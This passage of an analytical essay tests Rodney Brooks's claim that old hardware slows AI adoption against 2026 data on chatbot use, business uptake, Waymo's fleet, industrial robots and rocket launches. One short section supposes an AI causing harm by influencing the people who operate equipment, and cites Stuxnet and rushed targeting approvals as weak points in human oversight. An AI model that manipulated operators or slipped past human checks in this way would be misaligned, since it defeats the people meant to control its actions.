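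Brooks has two good replies. First, the Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017, the year of his essay, so even software with a generous budget and a determined customer took nine years to reach this scale. Second, the chatbots spread quickly because the Pentagon had already spent decades buying computers and connecting them to networks. The hardware argument gives no reason to expect a delay where the equipment is already in place.

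His second reply would be that software can fail to spread even without a hardware problem. Mycin was a 1970s program that diagnosed infections and recommended antibiotics. Another of his readers recalled asking Bruce Buchanan, one of the researchers behind it, why hospitals had never used it. Buchanan answered that nobody wanted the legal liability. Liability is a real obstacle, and the one Narayanan and Kapoor describe, but it has nothing to do with the age of the hospital's equipment. The Pentagon's figures are also hard to reconcile with Brooks's 2017 statement that "almost all innovations in Robotics and AI" take far longer to deploy widely than people imagine.

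### Cheaper installation

AI might also reduce the cost of deploying AI. Brooks described weeks of study before a factory can change a production line, and that study is largely intellectual work. In *AutoPLC* (2025), Donghao Yang and colleagues tested whether AI could do one part of it, writing code for factory controllers. Their system takes a task description in ordinary language, looks up similar programs and the manufacturer's own functions, writes the code, checks it in the manufacturer's programming software, and corrects the errors. On a benchmark of 914 tasks, more than 90% of its programs compiled, meaning the software accepted them as valid code.

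A program that compiles can still do the wrong thing, which on a production line can injure someone. The benchmark also starts from a written description of the task, which may be the hardest thing to get in an old plant. If only one or two older employees understand the system, somebody has to find out what it does before an AI can rewrite it. AI of this kind could shorten the weeks of study considerably, but it would do little to speed up the rewiring, because the cables still have to be moved.

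A lower price may not persuade buyers either. Brooks describes a cleaning robot that his company iRobot developed for shops in the 1990s. It combined sweeping, wet cleaning and polishing, which had required three separate machines. Nobody adopted the automatic version, but customers did take a human-operated version that iRobot licensed, which needed only a third of the labour.

*AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, points out that individuals, including doctors and lawyers, were already using chatbots at work without waiting for their institutions to decide. The group also expects AI to speed up AI research, which can happen inside a few companies while hospitals, factories and the rest of the economy change slowly. The forecast could easily be wrong about how much AI will speed up research, but old equipment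 is a weak reason for thinking so, because these companies constantly buy new computers. At most, hardware limits them through the supply of chips, data centres and electricity.

### Horses and cars

The reader who told Brooks that cars had replaced horse-drawn carriages in less than two decades also compared his scepticism to dismissing global warming. Brooks replied that there were data on global warming but "no evidence at all that super intelligence machines are possible", and that people cannot let every imaginable danger paralyse them. His reply answers the worry about superintelligence but does not address how fast cars spread.

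The reader was roughly right about the United States. Americans had about 8,000 registered cars in 1900, 458,000 in 1910, 8 million in 1920 and 23 million in 1930. Someone used to carriages in 1908, when Ford introduced the Model T, would have seen few carriages in most cities by the late 1920s.

Two facts make the example less damaging for Brooks. Carl Benz patented his motor car in 1886, so counting from the invention, as Brooks tends to do, cars took about forty years. Horses also lasted much longer on farms, where tractors had to replace them. American farms had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920, 14 million in 1940 and 3 million in 1960. The car also spread partly by enlarging the market, since millions of buyers had never owned a carriage and had no old vehicle to wear out first. The B-52 arrived quickly because the Air Force was willing to retire the B-36 after eleven years.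 Long service lives delay a new machine most when the market is not growing and owners refuse to scrap what they have.

### AI that acts through people

In his hardware reply to the paper clip scenario, Brooks assumes that an AI would have to rebuild equipment before it could do harm. It may not have to if it can influence the people who already operate the equipment. A B-52 crew will attack a target that a computer system has recommended and an officer has approved, however old the aircraft is. The safeguard is the officer's judgement, which depends on enough time and good information. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Many people were working on them at once, so each decision may have taken much longer, but the pace suggests that checking every recommendation thoroughly would be hard.

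Software can change how a factory's existing equipment runs without any rewiring, though Brooks is right that many controllers are not on an open network and are harder to reach as a result. In 2010 security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a computer worm that had altered the programs of Siemens controllers at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant and made centrifuges spin at damaging speeds. The plant was cut off from the internet, and the worm probably got in on USB drives. The attackers did need detailed knowledge of that particular plant and, most likely, the resources of a government, so Brooks could fairly say that the variety of old factories protects them from any single attack that would work everywhere. How much protection this gives depends on how much work it takes to study each plant and write code for it, and AI would have to reduce that same work for factories to adopt it faster.

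## How fast AI software and AI machines have spread

If old equipment is the main obstacle, AI that runs on existing computers should spread quickly, unlike AI that needs new machines. Brooks now thinks habits matter as much, in which case even software should take about 20 years to spread. Figures from late 2026 can test both ideas, but they mean little unless readers know whom the researchers asked and what they counted as use.

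### People who use AI

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have surveyed Americans aged 18 to 64 about generative AI since August 2024. According to their *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, they ask employed people whether they use it for work and whether they use it outside work. Anyone who answers yes to either question counts as a user, however rarely they use it.

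By that measure, 45% of working-age adults used generative AI in late 2024 (Bick, Blandin and Deming, *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, 2024). The share reached 54.6% in 2025 (Bick, Blandin and Deming, *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, 2025) and 60.8% in August 2026 (Harvard University, *GenAI Adoption Tracker*). It is still rising, but it gained about ten percentage points in the first year and only about six in the second. Among people with jobs, 40.5% now use generative AI for work.

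The three economists compare AI with older technologies by measuring from the release of each one's first mass-market product. For the personal computer that was IBM's PC in 1981, and for generative AI it was ChatGPT in November 2022. In 2024 they found that AI was spreading at work about as fast as the PC had, and faster than either the PC or the internet when use at home was included. According to the tracker's current version, AI reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time the PC took. That figure is hard to reconcile with the 40.5% on the same page. Use at work may have fallen from an earlier peak, or the comparison may define use at work differently.

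As Brooks's 2017 argument implies, the comparison also favours AI because an employer in 1985 had to buy an expensive new machine for each desk.

Worldwide counts are larger but less precise. In October 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that the company's Gemini app had reached one billion users, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). That is about one person in eight, less than four years after Google launched the chatbot as Bard. Xinhua does not report how often someone has to open the app to be counted as a user. Google also supplies the software for most of the world's smartphones, so it can easily show Gemini to people who never looked for it.

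Brooks claims that software takes 20 years to go from a "really solidly engineered product to mass adoption", provided the machines to run it already exist. ChatGPT is four years old and three in five working-age Americans use generative AI, so the claim is wrong for individuals. But Brooks expected a delay because firms do not rush to re-engineer their business around new software, and we can't tell from a count of users whether firms have done so.

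### Firms, and how much they use it

Estimates of AI use by businesses vary widely. In the US Census Bureau's regular survey of a large sample of firms, about 18% say they have used AI in the previous two weeks, according to a Federal Reserve analysis covered by the trade site TechInformed. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product or service in September 2026. Its data appear to come from Ramp, a business payments company whose customers may well be keener on new software than most businesses. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms actively used AI.

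Firm size explains much of the gap. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of US firms but employ only 26.6% of workers, while those with 250 or more make up just 0.9% of firms and employ 56.2%. Counting every firm equally therefore produces a low figure. The Federal Reserve analysis also includes an estimate that weights firms by employment, which is 78%. Both figures can be right, because the first better indicates the share of firms that have decided to use AI and the second the share of workers employed by those firms.

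AI use also varies widely by industry. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney et al., 2024) reported from Census survey data that about 18% of information firms used AI, compared with 1.4% of construction firms. The Census Bureau has since widened its question from AI use in producing goods or services to use in any business function, so part of the later rise comes from the new wording. In the newer figures, about 33% of professional services firms and 30% of finance firms use AI. Worker-reported use has grown fastest in manufacturing, though from a lower level. That growth includes office work, such as an accountant asking a chatbot about a spreadsheet, so it is compatible with what plant engineers said about keeping AI away from the production line.

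Use is shallow almost everywhere. In the August 2026 survey, workers spent 5.3% of all working hours using generative AI and saved 2.1% of working hours by doing so. Bick, Blandin and Deming's estimate for 2024, which Narayanan and Kapoor cite, was that workers used it for between 0.5% and 3.5% of hours, so depth of use has grown. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, linked the survey answers to detailed occupations and tasks, and called adoption "widespread but shallow". The St. Louis Fed's summary of that research, also titled *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), reports that the share of workers using AI is at least a fifth in more than 80% of occupations, but at least half in only 40% of occupations and on fewer than 3% of job tasks.

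A little arithmetic shows how so many users can produce so small an effect. If users work average hours, the survey implies that they spend about 13% of their time with AI, or five hours of a 40-hour week, and that each of those hours saves about 24 minutes, or 40% of an hour. The saving across all workers is then:

40.5% (workers who use AI) × 13% (their hours with it) × 40% (time saved per hour) ≈ 2.1%

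The three numbers are fairly large, but their product is only 2.1%. Over almost four years, that is about half a percentage point a year, which would be hard to pick out in national productivity figures even if workers put all the saved time into extra output. They may instead spend it on better work, on checking what the AI wrote, or on nothing in particular. The savings are also workers' own estimates, and people are not very good at judging how long a task would have taken without AI.

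Executives report even less effect. Those whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. They expected productivity to rise 1.4% and employment to fall 0.7% over the next three. The survey dates from before March 2026, and models have improved a great deal since, so its results are already a little dated. Still, a firm about to reorganise itself around a new technology would expect more than a 1.4% gain over three years. On this evidence, Brooks could still be right about firms, but four years is too short a time to tell.

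### Where software meets the laboratory

Scientists are among the heaviest users, and much of their work ends in a physical test. *AI in Science* (Codreanu and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half used AI every day, and the scientists said it saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. By comparison, the US survey implies that AI saves the typical user at work about two hours a week.

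About 41% of the scientists also said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25% said it had shrunk. The researchers conclude that when AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing and checking. For example, if a project takes six months of reading, planning and writing and six months of experiments, and AI halves the first part, the project still takes nine months. The scientist also has new ideas before the old ones have been tested.

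This is close to what Brooks would predict, but his 2017 argument covers only part of it. Some tests wait for an instrument or for cells to grow, while others wait for a person to read a proof or check code. A longer backlog isn't necessarily bad, because a scientist with more good ideas can test the best ones first. Scientists who have the time may also think of more hypotheses than they could ever test, even with better equipment.

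### Self-driving cars

In 2017 Brooks wrote that self-driving cars could take four, five or six decades from Dickmanns's 1987 motorway run to reach real deployment. That would put deployment between 2027 and 2047. In his later account, Brooks says that few people thought such cars practical until 2007, when the US defence research agency DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles in a mock town. He first rode in a Google prototype on a public highway in 2012.

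Google's project became Waymo, which opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Brooks's *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026) puts its fleet at about 1,500 vehicles in May 2025, and DiMauro's *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (2026) puts it at 4,000 in October 2026. The fleet has therefore been doubling about once a year. Semafor reported that the company wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to Reuters' *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports* (2026).

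According to *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026), Waymo operates in 15 US cities and lists 15 more as "up next". It gave 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as the year before, and by February 2026 it was giving over 400,000 rides a week. In California alone, it gave about 357,000 rides a week in September, 50% more than a year earlier, according to the state regulator's published data, reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

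These are tiny numbers beside the whole US fleet, in which 4,000 cars are about 14 in every million. But each one works hard. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, passes on Bloomberg's estimates of more than 1,200 Waymos in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles. If those cities account for nearly all the California rides, each car gives up to 24 a day. (Brooks wrote in August that Waymo had a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco. That is the size of its national fleet, so he may have mixed up the two.)

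The service is also expensive. The Alphabet division that contains Waymo and other businesses lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. Waymo's cars had no passenger aboard for nearly 48% of the miles they drove in California that quarter, up from 41% in the previous quarter. Waymo kept its cars off freeways from May until the end of July after several safety incidents, and rides fell over the summer. Money, permits and how well its cars drive now limit Waymo, while old cars on the road have little effect.

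### Are the cars really driverless?

In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks describes three groups of people who support Waymo's cars. Customer agents talk to passengers, remote staff give a car instructions when its software cannot determine how to proceed, and gig workers go out to shut doors left open. In January 2026, he wrote that the remote staff were believed to step in every few miles.

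In the California data, they seem to do this much less often. Waymo recorded 161,824 stops for remote assistance in the third quarter, or 4.9 per 1,000 miles. Based on Bloomberg's fleet estimates, that is somewhat less than one stop per car per day. The count may leave out questions that staff answer while a car is still moving, so the true rate could be higher. But if each stop takes a few minutes, one person could look after many cars, and Waymo would keep most of what it saves on drivers' wages. Brooks expects the rate of human intervention to decide whether the business is profitable. That rate did not improve between the second quarter and the third.

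An average can also hide the worst days. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a stop sign, but they sometimes asked a person to confirm. They encountered more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and requests came in faster than staff could answer them. Cars blocked junctions, and Waymo paused the service. Unlike a taxi company with human drivers, Waymo has thousands of cars that may all need the same few people at once.

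### How Brooks has scored himself

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and spaceflight, and he has scored them every year since. Many take the form "no earlier than" a given year. Such a prediction is wrong only if the event happens before that year, so it counts as correct even if the event never happens. The list can therefore show whether Brooks was too pessimistic, but it is a poor test of whether he can predict when something will happen. He thinks he was slightly too optimistic overall.

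Brooks predicted that driverless taxis would not serve 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028, and in mid-2026 he marked this as correct 18 months early. He had expected Waymo to double from five cities to ten during 2026 and did not expect it to grow fivefold in 2027. Waymo has since reached 15, more than he expected, but to reach 50 it would have to add 35 more by the end of 2027, and it has named only 15 of those. The forecast therefore looks safe, even though Brooks made it harder to meet by agreeing to count services that rely on remote help.

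Brooks was stricter about another prediction. In 2018 he wrote that no driverless taxi in a major US city would pick people up and drop them off wherever they liked, even within a limited area, before 2032. In January 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years early. To most passengers, this is the service he described, but he has not marked the prediction as wrong, because people still help the cars and the cars do not always stop where he asks. The second reason is fair, since he specified arbitrary locations. The first is harder to accept because he has waived it for the 50 cities.

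Other forecasters did far worse. Brooks keeps a chart of 20 forecasts about self-driving cars that he collected in 2017, mostly from car and technology executives. Eighteen of them were due to come true by the end of 2025, and by his count none had.

### Robots and rockets

General Motors put the first factory robot, the Unimate, to work in 1961, the year the Air Force received its first B-52H. The International Federation of Robotics, in *World Robotics 2025*, counted 4.66 million industrial robots in use at the end of 2024, 9% more than a year earlier. At that rate the number doubles about every eight years. Factories installed 542,000 robots that year; roughly 70% added to the total, and the rest replaced old ones. Most industrial robots repeat movements that an engineer has programmed and use little or no AI, so the count is a guide to how fast factories buy automated machines of any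 kind. Factories buy robots steadily, but much more slowly than people have taken up chatbots.

Brooks says he did not foresee how quickly launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket would grow. The company had launched it 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times by the start of 2026. Brooks describes this as growth of 38% a year for eight years, which he considers very high for any complex technology. His figure matches the growth in the cumulative number of launches. Launches per year grew a little more slowly, from 18 in 2017 to about 165 in 2025, or roughly 32% a year.

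Falcon 9 is not an AI system, but it shows that expensive hardware can spread quickly when one company controls most of its production and use. SpaceX builds the rockets, reuses the boosters, and is its own customer for about half the launches, most of which carry satellites for its Starlink internet service, so it did not have to persuade thousands of cautious owners to replace equipment that still worked. Waymo, which runs its own fleet, is closer to this position than a carmaker selling to families or a supplier selling controllers to factories.

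Brooks himself gives the more extreme example of Germany, which fired 3,172 armed V-2 rockets in the last eight months of the Second World War, more than five times the total number of Falcon 9 launches up to 2026. A government at war will pay more for speed than most private buyers would.

A technology that starts from almost nothing takes a long time to become common, even if it grows very fast. If Waymo's fleet kept doubling every year, it would equal 5% of the number of cars now on US roads in about 12 years. At Brooks's figure of 38% growth a year, it would take about 25 years.

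| Technology | Start | Present reach | New equipment at the point of use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI in the US | 2022 (ChatGPT) | 60.8% of adults aged 18–64; 5.3% of working hours | No |
| Gemini app | 2023 (as Bard) | 1 billion users | No |
| Waymo's driverless taxis | 1987 (Dickmanns's van); 2020 (public service) | 4,000 cars in 15 US cities | Yes, cars and depots |
| Industrial robots | 1961 | 4.66 million at the end of 2024 | Yes, and often a new factory layout |
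| Falcon 9 (not AI) | 2010 | 582 launches by the start of 2026 | Yes, rockets and launch pads |
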